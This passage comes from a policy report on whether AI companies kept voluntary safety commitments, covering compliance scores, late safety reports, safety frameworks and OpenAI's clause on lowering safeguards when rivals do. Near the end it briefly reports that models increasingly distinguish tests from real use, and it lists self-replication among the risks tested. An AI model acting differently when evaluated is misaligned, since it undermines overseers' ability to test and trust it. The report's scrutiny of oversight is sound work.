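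OpenAI passed because it had described an internal service, AccessManager, that controls access to sensitive resources including weights. Cohere failed because the scorers did not accept its statement to customers, that only employees who needed access for their role could reach its cloud infrastructure and "other sensitive tools", as a statement about weights. Anthropic failed for the same reason, since its Responsible Scaling Policy covered access management in general terms. Google passed, although the published justification mentions only access controls for necessary personnel and doesn't mention weights either. Palantir passed by default because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer. Microsoft also passed, bringing the total to four of 16 companies.

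Cohere and Anthropic may well have restricted access to their weights. Their zeros mean only that the scorers found no sufficiently specific public statement saying so. Google's pass seems inconsistent with the other two decisions, and some unevenness of this kind is likely in any set of 480 judgements.

### The scores

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%. Anthropic followed with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. IBM was next at 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only in July 2024, about five months before the cutoff.

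The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its members averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Adding up the released scores by commitment gives this breakdown:

| Commitment | Indicators | All 16 companies | Forum members | Other ten |
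|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 4 | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 83% | 35% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Help with large problems | 3 | 35% | 50% | 27% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% | 75% | 10% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% | 44% | 10% |

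Some indicators required very little. All 16 companies passed the one on joining a forum for safety standards because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the one on sharing information with government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models. No company passed the one on helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI got no credit for it because the fund's stated aim covered what AI can do but not its nature, limits or effects.

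Wang and colleagues found the low scores on rewards for reporting flaws especially surprising, because a company that wants outsiders to report flaws benefits from advertising the reward. Low scores on weight security have a more innocent explanation, since publishing details of a defence can help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, which suggests to the researchers that others could disclose more without weakening their defences.

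The headline figures differ between versions of the paper. The average score is 52% in the abstract on the conference proceedings' web page, 54% in the published paper's abstract, and 53.3% in its body. The last figure matches the released scores. For weight security, the abstract gives 17% and the body gives 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, whose three default passes raise the average from 16.7% to 22.9%, although the text still lists it among 11 companies with a score of zero.

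Default passes also inflate the watermarking score. The commitment concerns AI-generated sound and images, and half of the companies made no models that produce either, so they passed all four indicators without doing anything. Recomputing the average from the released scores shows how much such choices matter:

| Scores included | Average |
|---|---|
| All 30 indicators | 53.3% |
| All 30, with each of the eight commitments weighted equally | 49.1% |
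| Without watermarking | 47.4% |
| Without watermarking for the eight companies it did not apply to | 50.0% |
| Without weight security | 56.7% |
| Without watermarking or weight security | 50.5% |

The average score stays between 47% and 57% however one computes it. The lead of the Frontier Model Forum's members is just as robust, and excluding watermarking widens it from 34 percentage points to 37.

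### What a zero means

Companies could fail an indicator even when they had reported relevant work, so an average score of 53% does not mean they broke 47% of their promises. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but scored 0 on all three red-teaming indicators because the scorers could not tell which risks the internal exercises covered or how Salesforce had organized the external ones. Apple published figures on how its models responded to adversarial prompts, but failed the indicator on reporting safety evaluations because the rubric required tests for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or harm to children.

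The rubric could also be generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with the child-safety organizations Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

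A score of zero comes closest to proving a breach on public reporting, because this was the only commitment that required companies to publish, so a missing document is itself a failure to deliver. The White House text says safety reports should include the results of adversarial testing used to judge whether a model was fit for release. Only Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI passed that indicator. Amazon and Google described such testing in their technical reports but left out the results. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI passed the indicator on safety evaluations.

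Even here, one of the first seven signatories could argue that the scope clause exempted its flagship model. Some of the scores on public reporting probably reflect real breaches, but a critic would have to check each apparent breach against that clause before counting it.

High scores are also hard to interpret, because the study has no baseline from before the companies signed. The automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signatures. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children through its role in a task force against child abuse material, but the cited source dates from 2019. A company that would have done everything on the list anyway gets the same score as one that did it because of the commitments. The study therefore cannot show whether the commitments had any effect.

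### Why the frontier companies scored highest

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which compete directly to build the most capable models, received the three highest scores. If competition makes companies drop their safeguards, one would expect the companies competing hardest to have the worst scores, not the best.

Part of the gap comes from the rubric. The Forum's members got credit for two of the information-sharing indicators, on sharing with other companies and on belonging to a forum that circulates information about risks, largely because they were members. Without these indicators, the members score 73% and the others 42%, which narrows the gap by only about three points.

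Public scrutiny is a more plausible explanation for the differences in scores than money. Journalists, officials and researchers follow the leading laboratories closely, so an omission is more likely to embarrass them. Money may help, since a company needs staff to run a bug bounty programme or write a long safety report, but Apple came last and Nvidia scored 50%, and both are rich. The commitments also suited some companies better than others. Wang and colleagues point out that promises about weight security made little sense for signatories that mostly did not develop models.

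Companies that signed earlier also scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff. They suggest that the first group's existing business practices were closer to the commitments. If so, that group's high scores partly reflect what its members were already doing. Inflection signed with the first group but never joined the Forum, and it scored 37%, below the September group's average. This is only one company, but its score suggests that the signing date was not the most important factor.

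Competition may still affect how carefully a company carries out a practice, but the indicators mostly measure whether the practice exists. In 2024 Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower told the Post. OpenAI nevertheless passed all three red-teaming indicators, none of which measures how long the testing took or whether its results could have delayed a release.

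The scores fit the idea that commercial incentives influence which promises companies keep. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since capabilities sell the product. Far fewer companies published evaluations of severe risks, which might put customers off. However, a monopolist would also prefer good publicity to bad, so this pattern is only weak evidence for the third premise, that pressure from rivals is to blame.

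### Two earlier checks

For the commitments' first anniversary in July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, she found more evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on information sharing, rewards for reporting flaws, and public reporting.

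Wang and colleagues write that their findings largely agree with hers. The two reviews agree less on the six companies that answered her, which are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. In the later scores, these companies did better on all three areas she found weak (83%, 75% and 81%) than on red-teaming (67%). Some of the difference may come from new documents in the five months between her article and the scorers' cutoff, and some from the decision to count Forum membership as information sharing. The difference also shows how much a ranking of the commitments depends on the standard a reviewer applies to each.

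Transformer judged the companies more favourably on the letter of the promises but more harshly on their substance. Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch thought that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often implementing them weakly. He asked whether a company's conduct arguably fitted the wording, while Wang and colleagues required public proof that it met a fairly demanding interpretation, so they could find much lower compliance in similar conduct.

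The two reviews agree about the range of dangers companies tested for. The risks listed in the White House text include self-replication, a model's capacity to copy itself. Stein-Perlman said Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company did not test for it specifically but did assess its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor. Only Anthropic and OpenAI passed the later study's indicator on covering every listed risk.

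The two reviews conflict over OpenAI's bug bounty programme. Stein-Perlman had faulted it for excluding problems with the models themselves. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both bounty points, saying it had extended the programme to model issues, and cited OpenAI's own 2023 announcement as evidence. An advocate who says OpenAI broke this promise and a defender who says it kept it can therefore each cite a published review.

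### How to write a promise that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues recommend better commitments and do not conclude from the scores that governments should replace them with law. They say each commitment should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A promise to do internal red-teaming, for instance, doesn't specify how much testing is enough. They also recommend that governments fit commitments to each company's business, or to its place in the chain from training a model to selling a product built on it. The White House did some of this in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations because they run different platforms.

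The third recommendation is that companies publish proof of what they have done. For example, six months after signing on, a company might report what it had done about each commitment and whether it had acted differently because of the promise. Reporting that difference would begin to supply the missing baseline, though the company would be judging for itself what it would have done without the promise. Wang and colleagues praise a web page on which Anthropic lists its commitments alongside the actions it has taken, but they note that the page does not establish that those actions are sufficient.

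The researchers' disputes with other companies show why a signatory's own assessment is not enough. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits. The researchers credited that material under public reporting and required information sharing to go beyond what was already public. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty programme but got no points because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

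In the repeated game between two companies, better reporting would raise the chance that somebody detects a broken promise. It would add no penalty, so it would change a company's conduct only if customers, employees or rivals reacted to what they learned. The advice applies equally to statutes, because a regulator would struggle to enforce a duty to "empower trust and safety teams" for the same reason that the scorers struggled to assess that commitment.

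Wang and colleagues write that "little evidence exists" on the strengths and weaknesses of either voluntary or mandatory AI policies, because many of them are so new. Their study has no comparison group of companies legally required to do the same things, so it cannot show whether a statute with the same eight requirements would have produced an average score above 53%.

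## Safety frameworks and safety reports that came late or not at all

Wang and colleagues checked what companies had published by the end of 2024, but not whether they had published it on time.

The Seoul signatories promised a safety framework by a known date, but neither they nor the White House signatories set a date for the safety reports that accompany individual models. So calling one of those reports late is a judgement about what the company implied.

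### Which companies met the Seoul deadline

The companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the AI summit that opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. METR listed the published frameworks shortly after the deadline, and the December 2025 edition of its list shows what had changed by then.

| Record | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Finished framework on the early-2025 list | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
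| Draft on the early-2025 list, finished later | xAI |
| Nothing on the early-2025 list, framework later | Nvidia |
| A related document that METR does not count | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Nine of the 16 original signatories (excluding Magic, which joined later) had a finished framework around the deadline. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Nvidia was probably late by weeks rather than months, since METR already counted 12 frameworks in a March 2025 report. The later joiners may have had little notice, since the British government's page added new names only three days before the summit.

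The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, applied a stricter test in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, grading the 16 original signatories on every component of the promise. In February 2025 it announced that ten had publicly fallen short, including Meta, which had published a framework. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. These grades are one organization's opinion of quality. Depending on the test, six or nine of the 16 kept the promise.

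The deadline does seem to have prompted many companies to publish. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. That implies about five at the end of 2024, compared with 11 on METR's list a few weeks into 2025, counting xAI's draft. Roughly six companies therefore published within weeks of the deadline. They may have had other reasons to write a framework that winter, but the promise is the obvious explanation for so many publishing so close together. The White House scores had no baseline, so they could not provide similar evidence of what companies would have done without a promise.

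The number of signatories with a published framework was still 12 in December 2025, and it is unclear whether any of the remaining six has published one since. Later work on frameworks came from companies that already had one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's at version 3.4, the ninth version since September 2023.

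Competition is a poor explanation for the missing frameworks, because the companies that compete hardest at the frontier all published something by the deadline. Skipping a framework also gains a company little, since writing one doesn't delay a product. The signatories promised a framework without making an exception for companies that trailed the leaders, although a company far behind could argue that it had nothing to report, because AGORA's copy of the Seoul text limits the commitments to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

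### xAI's missed date

xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft and then missed a date it had set for itself. The draft was eight pages long, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. Writing for the Midas Project, Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes it as largely placeholders. xAI was to publish the final version by 10 May 2025. The Midas Project pointed out that the date had passed without one, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that week.

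xAI (2025) dated the finished *Risk Management Framework* 20 August. That was 102 days after its own deadline and just over six months after the summit. The new document described thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", so xAI had repaired the delay without committing itself to very much.

xAI (2025) replaced the framework on 30 December with one written to comply with California's transparency law for frontier AI, which took effect two days later. xAI (2026) put a further version into force on 30 June 2026. An advocate of binding law could make something of this sequence, because xAI was months late with a document it had only promised and had one ready when a statute required it. But by December xAI already had a text to adapt, which would have made the second task easier under any rule.

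### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had promised three times to report on its models. The White House commitments called for a report on each significant new public release within their scope. In October 2023 Google agreed to follow the G7 governments' code of conduct, which asks companies to "publicly report" what their advanced systems can and cannot do. In Seoul it repeated that promise and also agreed to explain how governments and other outsiders are involved, if at all, in assessing its models' risks. None of these promises sets a deadline. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), published two weeks after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report, compared the company's conduct with all three promises.

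Their articles, TIME and a timeline in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* give the following sequence for 2025:

- **25 March:** Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model and advertises it as ahead of its rivals on common benchmarks. Within days it offers the model to all users of its free service.
- **2 April:** A spokesperson tells Fortune that Google tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming".
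- **3 April:** Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, tells TechCrunch that the model has no report because the release is experimental. Google would publish one at the production launch.
- **16 April:** Google relabels the model a "preview" and publishes a model card, 22 days after the release.
- **28 April:** Google updates the card with a 17-page document that describes specific evaluations and mentions outside testers without naming them.
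- **Late June:** A longer technical report appears.
- **29 August:** PauseAI, a campaign group, publishes an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accuse Google of breaking its Seoul promises.

In April, Google called the suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). In August, it said it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul.

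The dispute over the duty to report depends on whether a promise to report on a release means reporting at the time of release. It most naturally does, because users need to know about a model's risks before they start using it, and a company that wanted two months could have asked for two months. However, requiring same-day publication could lead safety staff to rush their tests or put paperwork ahead of more useful work. Google could have avoided the argument by stating an interval, as the parliamentarians asked it to do for future models. They also asked it to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible. That would rule out the "experimental" defence, which is weak anyway for a model that Google had offered to hundreds of millions of people.

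PauseAI also alleged that Google had violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology suspected that Google hadn't finished testing, because the first card had so few results, but he acknowledged that Google might have finished and been holding the results back until the full release. Google said it had tested the model before releasing it. It admitted to TIME that it had given the model to the UK's AI Security Institute only after the release, but under the Seoul text, companies consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The public evidence does not establish that Google broke this promise.

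PauseAI's strongest case concerns Google's promise to explain the role of outsiders. In April, Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether governments had tested the model, and its updated model card did not name the testers. By the time of the letter, Google had told TIME that the institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had received the model. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the parliamentarians' complaint that Google had before that refused to confirm whether agencies such as the institute took part. Google gave the explanation five months after the release, through a journalist. Because the promise had no deadline, even this lapse is easier to call evasive than to prove a breach.

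Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group had focused on Google partly because its AI laboratory is headquartered in London, so the choice of target is not evidence that Google had the worst record. Miller concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for regulation. Peter Kyle, who was responsible for technology policy, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would require leading companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the British government had reportedly delayed its plans for an AI law.

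### Four other disputed releases

OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, in early February 2025 without a safety report. It told TIME that it had tested the tool rigorously, and it published the safety report 22 days after the launch. OpenAI wrote in the safety report, dated 25 February, that models like this were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. METR notes that the warning applied to versions without safeguards. Even so, users had the tool for three weeks before they could read about a risk close to one of OpenAI's own thresholds. As with Gemini's report, no promise had set a date for publishing it.

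OpenAI did not plan to publish any safety report for GPT-4.1. It launched the model for software developers on 14 April 2025 and told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to a summary by AllSides (2025). OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan reply that OpenAI had also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had shown some risks in testing, though below the level at which OpenAI would withhold a model. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1's risks exceeded that level. A month later, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers.

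Whether OpenAI broke a promise over GPT-4.1 depends on the scope clause in the White House commitments, which is ambiguous and which OpenAI interpreted in its own favour. If the clause refers to the frontier of July 2023, OpenAI owed a report, because GPT-4.1 was well past GPT-4. If it refers to the frontier on release day, OpenAI had a reasonable defence, because stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro were already available. The Seoul definition of frontier AI supports the same defence.

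xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a report. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, notes that xAI had never joined the White House commitments but had signed the Seoul ones, which include public reporting. xAI did not answer her questions about whether a report existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless".

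TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had not released a safety report for Grok 4. xAI's model card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August, the same date as its finished safety framework, so either TIME missed the card or xAI posted it later than the printed date. In either case, the report came at least six weeks after the model. The delay was longer than Google's, and xAI had given no public reason for it.

Gallagher describes a later dispute over Google's 12 February 2026 upgrade of Deep Think, a slower and more powerful mode of Gemini 3. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that it had run further tests and found the update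 safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on the new model.

If she is right, users had an undocumented frontier model for seven days. But the passage she quotes commits Google to evaluate, and Google says it did. To establish a breach, one would have to know what the further tests covered and when Google ran them.

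### OpenAI's 20% computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never given it close to 20%.

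The pledge gave OpenAI until July 2027 to supply the 20% but set no schedule. OpenAI could have supplied it evenly, at 5 percentage points a year, or left most of it until the end, so in May 2024 nobody could prove that it had missed the total. Dissolving the team made delivery unlikely, although OpenAI could have assigned the computing power to other alignment researchers. There is no public account of how OpenAI allocated its chips, so outsiders have to rely on what former staff say.

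OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, not a fifth of whatever it would own later. If its computing power then grew tenfold, the pledge would amount to 2% of the new total. The promise therefore became easier to keep each year, which makes the reported failure harder to excuse by a lack of computing power.

When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This is better evidence of motive than exists for most of the late reports, because it comes from one of the people in charge of the work. But he described products taking priority inside OpenAI, and a company without close rivals might also prefer to spend scarce chips on things it can sell.

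### How often reports came on time

Because lists of failures leave out the releases that went as promised, the table below combines the disputed cases with other prominent releases by the same companies between February 2025 and February 2026. "Same day" means the report bears the launch date or the company issued it with the launch. It does not mean the report was thorough. For example, Kahn and Nolan note that AI safety experts criticized Meta's short card for Llama 4.

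| Release | Company | Release date | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | OpenAI | Early February 2025 | 25 February, 22 days later |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | None by mid-July 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | Same day |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April, 22 days later |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 5 April 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | None planned |
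| o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | Same day |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 22 May 2025 | Same day |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | Dated 20 August, at least 42 days later |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 12 November 2025 | Same day |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 17 November 2025 | Same day |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | Same day |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 November 2025 | Same day |
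| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | Same day |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update | Google | 12 February 2026 | No new report |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | Same day |

Eleven of the 17 releases had a safety report on release day, three got one between three and six weeks later, and three had none. Excluding GPT-4.1 and the Deep Think update, which their makers did not regard as new frontier models, 11 of 15 had a report on release day. Both figures probably understate how often the companies published on time, because the table includes every disputed case discussed here but only some of the undisputed ones.

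Anthropic published a safety report on release day for all three of its releases in the table, OpenAI for four of six, Google for two of four and xAI for one of three. Meta has only one release in the table, which is too few to judge.

Safety reports seem to have become more punctual. From February to July 2025, only four of nine releases had a same-day report, while from August onwards seven of eight did. The releases were few and chosen by hand, so part of the difference could be chance, and the table does not show whether the improvement continued after February 2026. But by late 2025, publishing a report on launch day was usual even at xAI. OpenAI also did so for a modest update. Its *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) is a short supplement that relies on the GPT-5 report to describe most of the safeguards.

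Embarrassment may have driven the change, since journalists had paid considerable attention to each of the early lapses. Law is another possible cause. The California statute, in the passage METR quotes, requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new frontier model. The improvement in the table began several months before that duty took effect in January 2026, but companies could have been preparing for it, and European duties were also coming into force. The statute's wording settles what counts as late, though a company could have used the same wording in a voluntary promise.

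### Evidence that rivals caused the delays

Critics blamed competition from the start. Bankston told Nolan and Kahn that companies that missed such basic commitments were "clearly releasing models too quickly in their competitive rush to dominate the field". He inferred the rush from the missing reports, so his remark is not independent evidence of why they were missing. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said the pressure to be faster and first had grown. Nolan and Kahn also mention a political cause, the Trump administration's lighter approach to AI regulation.

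When Google extended Gemini 2.5 Pro to free users in March 2025, it wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". That shows haste, but Google did not mention a rival, and Doshi said it wanted feedback before the production launch. If Google had finished its tests by 25 March, as it says, it could have published the report with the model by delaying the release until it had written up the results. In a race, that delay would have put Google at a disadvantage. But an internal rule that experimental models don't need a report would also explain the 22-day gap between the release and the report.

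Deep Research has the most suggestive timing. In late January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the new competitor on X and wrote that "we will pull up some releases". Deep Research came out about a week later, without its safety report. Altman had publicly admitted that a rival's model changed OpenAI's timetable, but he did not specify which releases he meant, and neither he nor OpenAI connected the change to the missing report.

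Other comparisons suggest that competition alone does not explain the late or missing reports. OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini two days after GPT-4.1, under the same commercial pressure, and published the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* with them. The difference was that OpenAI classed o3 and o4-mini as frontier models, but not GPT-4.1. Anthropic faced the same rivals and published on time. Competition among the laboratories did not obviously ease in the second half of 2025, when reports began to appear on launch day. Pressure from rivals may still have made late reports more likely at companies with weak internal rules. Testing that would require internal release schedules showing that a report was due before launch and that somebody waived it because of a competitor. None of the published accounts of these cases cites such a document.

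## What safety frameworks bind companies to, and the clauses about rivals

A company can publish its safety framework on time and still promise very little. An outsider will struggle to show that a company broke a framework that leaves every important decision to executives' judgement. If the framework ties safeguards to what rivals do, the company can lower them in response to rivals without breaking its own rules. Both possibilities arise from the wording of the frameworks, regardless of what companies have done in practice.

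### Scores for 12 frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They took the criteria from a 2025 proposal by team member Siméon Campos and others, which adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries to frontier AI.

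The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: how a company identifies risks, how it measures them and sets limits, what safeguards it uses, and who makes and checks its decisions. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% if its treatment is sketchy, 50% if moderate and 100% if exemplary. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider", because one purpose of a framework is to let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger arises.

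One criterion is whether a company has described, at least in words, the most harm it would accept from each kind of risk. Meta got 75% for listing the outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50% because it set a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control over a model. Google DeepMind got 10% for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. No company scored above 10% on a companion criterion, which requires a probability as well as a severity. For example, OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such an event it would accept.

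Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a hypothetical company would score if it copied the best provision among the 12 for each criterion.

| Heading | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
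| Measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The hypothetical 54% suggests that many low scores reflect choice, since some company has already published each of the stronger provisions. But a company can easily publish a strong provision it does not expect to need. Companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues class as frontier developers hold the top score on 16 criteria, and the researchers acknowledge that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write.

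Stelling and colleagues list several limitations of the scores. A company may do more in private than it publishes, or publish promises it does not keep. A framework gets credit for having a capability threshold even if the company set it too high to catch a dangerous model. The scorers often had to judge whether a passage deserved 25% or 50%. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers deliberately chose a benchmark more demanding than current practice.

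The ranking also depends on what a reviewer looks at. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind because its framework is more explicit, but AI Lab Watch, which considers conduct beyond the framework, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

### How much the companies leave to their own judgement

Few of the 12 companies made a firm promise to stop work if their safeguards fell short. Four tied for the best score on this criterion, at 50%. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development of a model with a Critical capability until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", and its tie with OpenAI shows how rough the scale is. Anthropic, the fourth,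 was scored on a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026. The other eight companies scored 25% or less.

Executives usually make the final decision. At OpenAI, a panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews each release that the framework covers and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and may accept whatever risk remains. They can also act without the panel, but a committee of OpenAI's board can reverse the decision. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. G42 went furthest on outside checks by promising annual external audits of its compliance.

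Companies also put off specifying their safeguards. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards for models at its High level but leaves the Critical standard undefined. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the update had "stronger requirements". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agreed that the new version was clearly better than the old one, but objected that OpenAI generally did not say how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Stelling and colleagues allow that such flexibility may be practical when nobody yet knows which safeguards will work, but it still leaves outsiders with little to hold a company to.

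### OpenAI's conditions for lowering safeguards

OpenAI's competitor clause is the most detailed of those in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied. It applies when another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to the ones OpenAI has committed to. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability. A rival's careless biology model would therefore not justify weaker safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI may make the change only if:

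- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges that it is making the change;
- OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The article correctly describes the kind of model the clause covers but omits two conditions. The rival must lack comparable safeguards, and OpenAI's safeguards must still be better than the rival's.

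The weak point of OpenAI's clause about rivals is that the company decides for itself whether a rival's model has reached the threshold and whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, and it has not promised to have anyone outside check. Companies already find it hard to test their own models because, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Testing a rival's model is harder still, since the rival may disclose little about its safeguards.

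OpenAI also takes rivals into account in a less visible way. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient, one factor it weighs is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' dangerous models and whatever is publicly known about their safeguards. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce anything when it uses this factor. OpenAI could conclude that modest safeguards are sufficient because rivals' models already pose the same danger, and never describe this as lowering its requirements. A strict reader could argue that the three conditions should govern any such reasoning, but the framework does not settle the point.

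OpenAI protects one part of the framework from this drift. The High level for biology is measured against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release can affect the safeguards OpenAI requires for a model but cannot stop the model from counting as High.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. If it did, the public acknowledgement should make that clear. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's August account of how it was handling its most dangerous model so far, describes only stricter safeguards.

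### Google DeepMind's and Meta's tests

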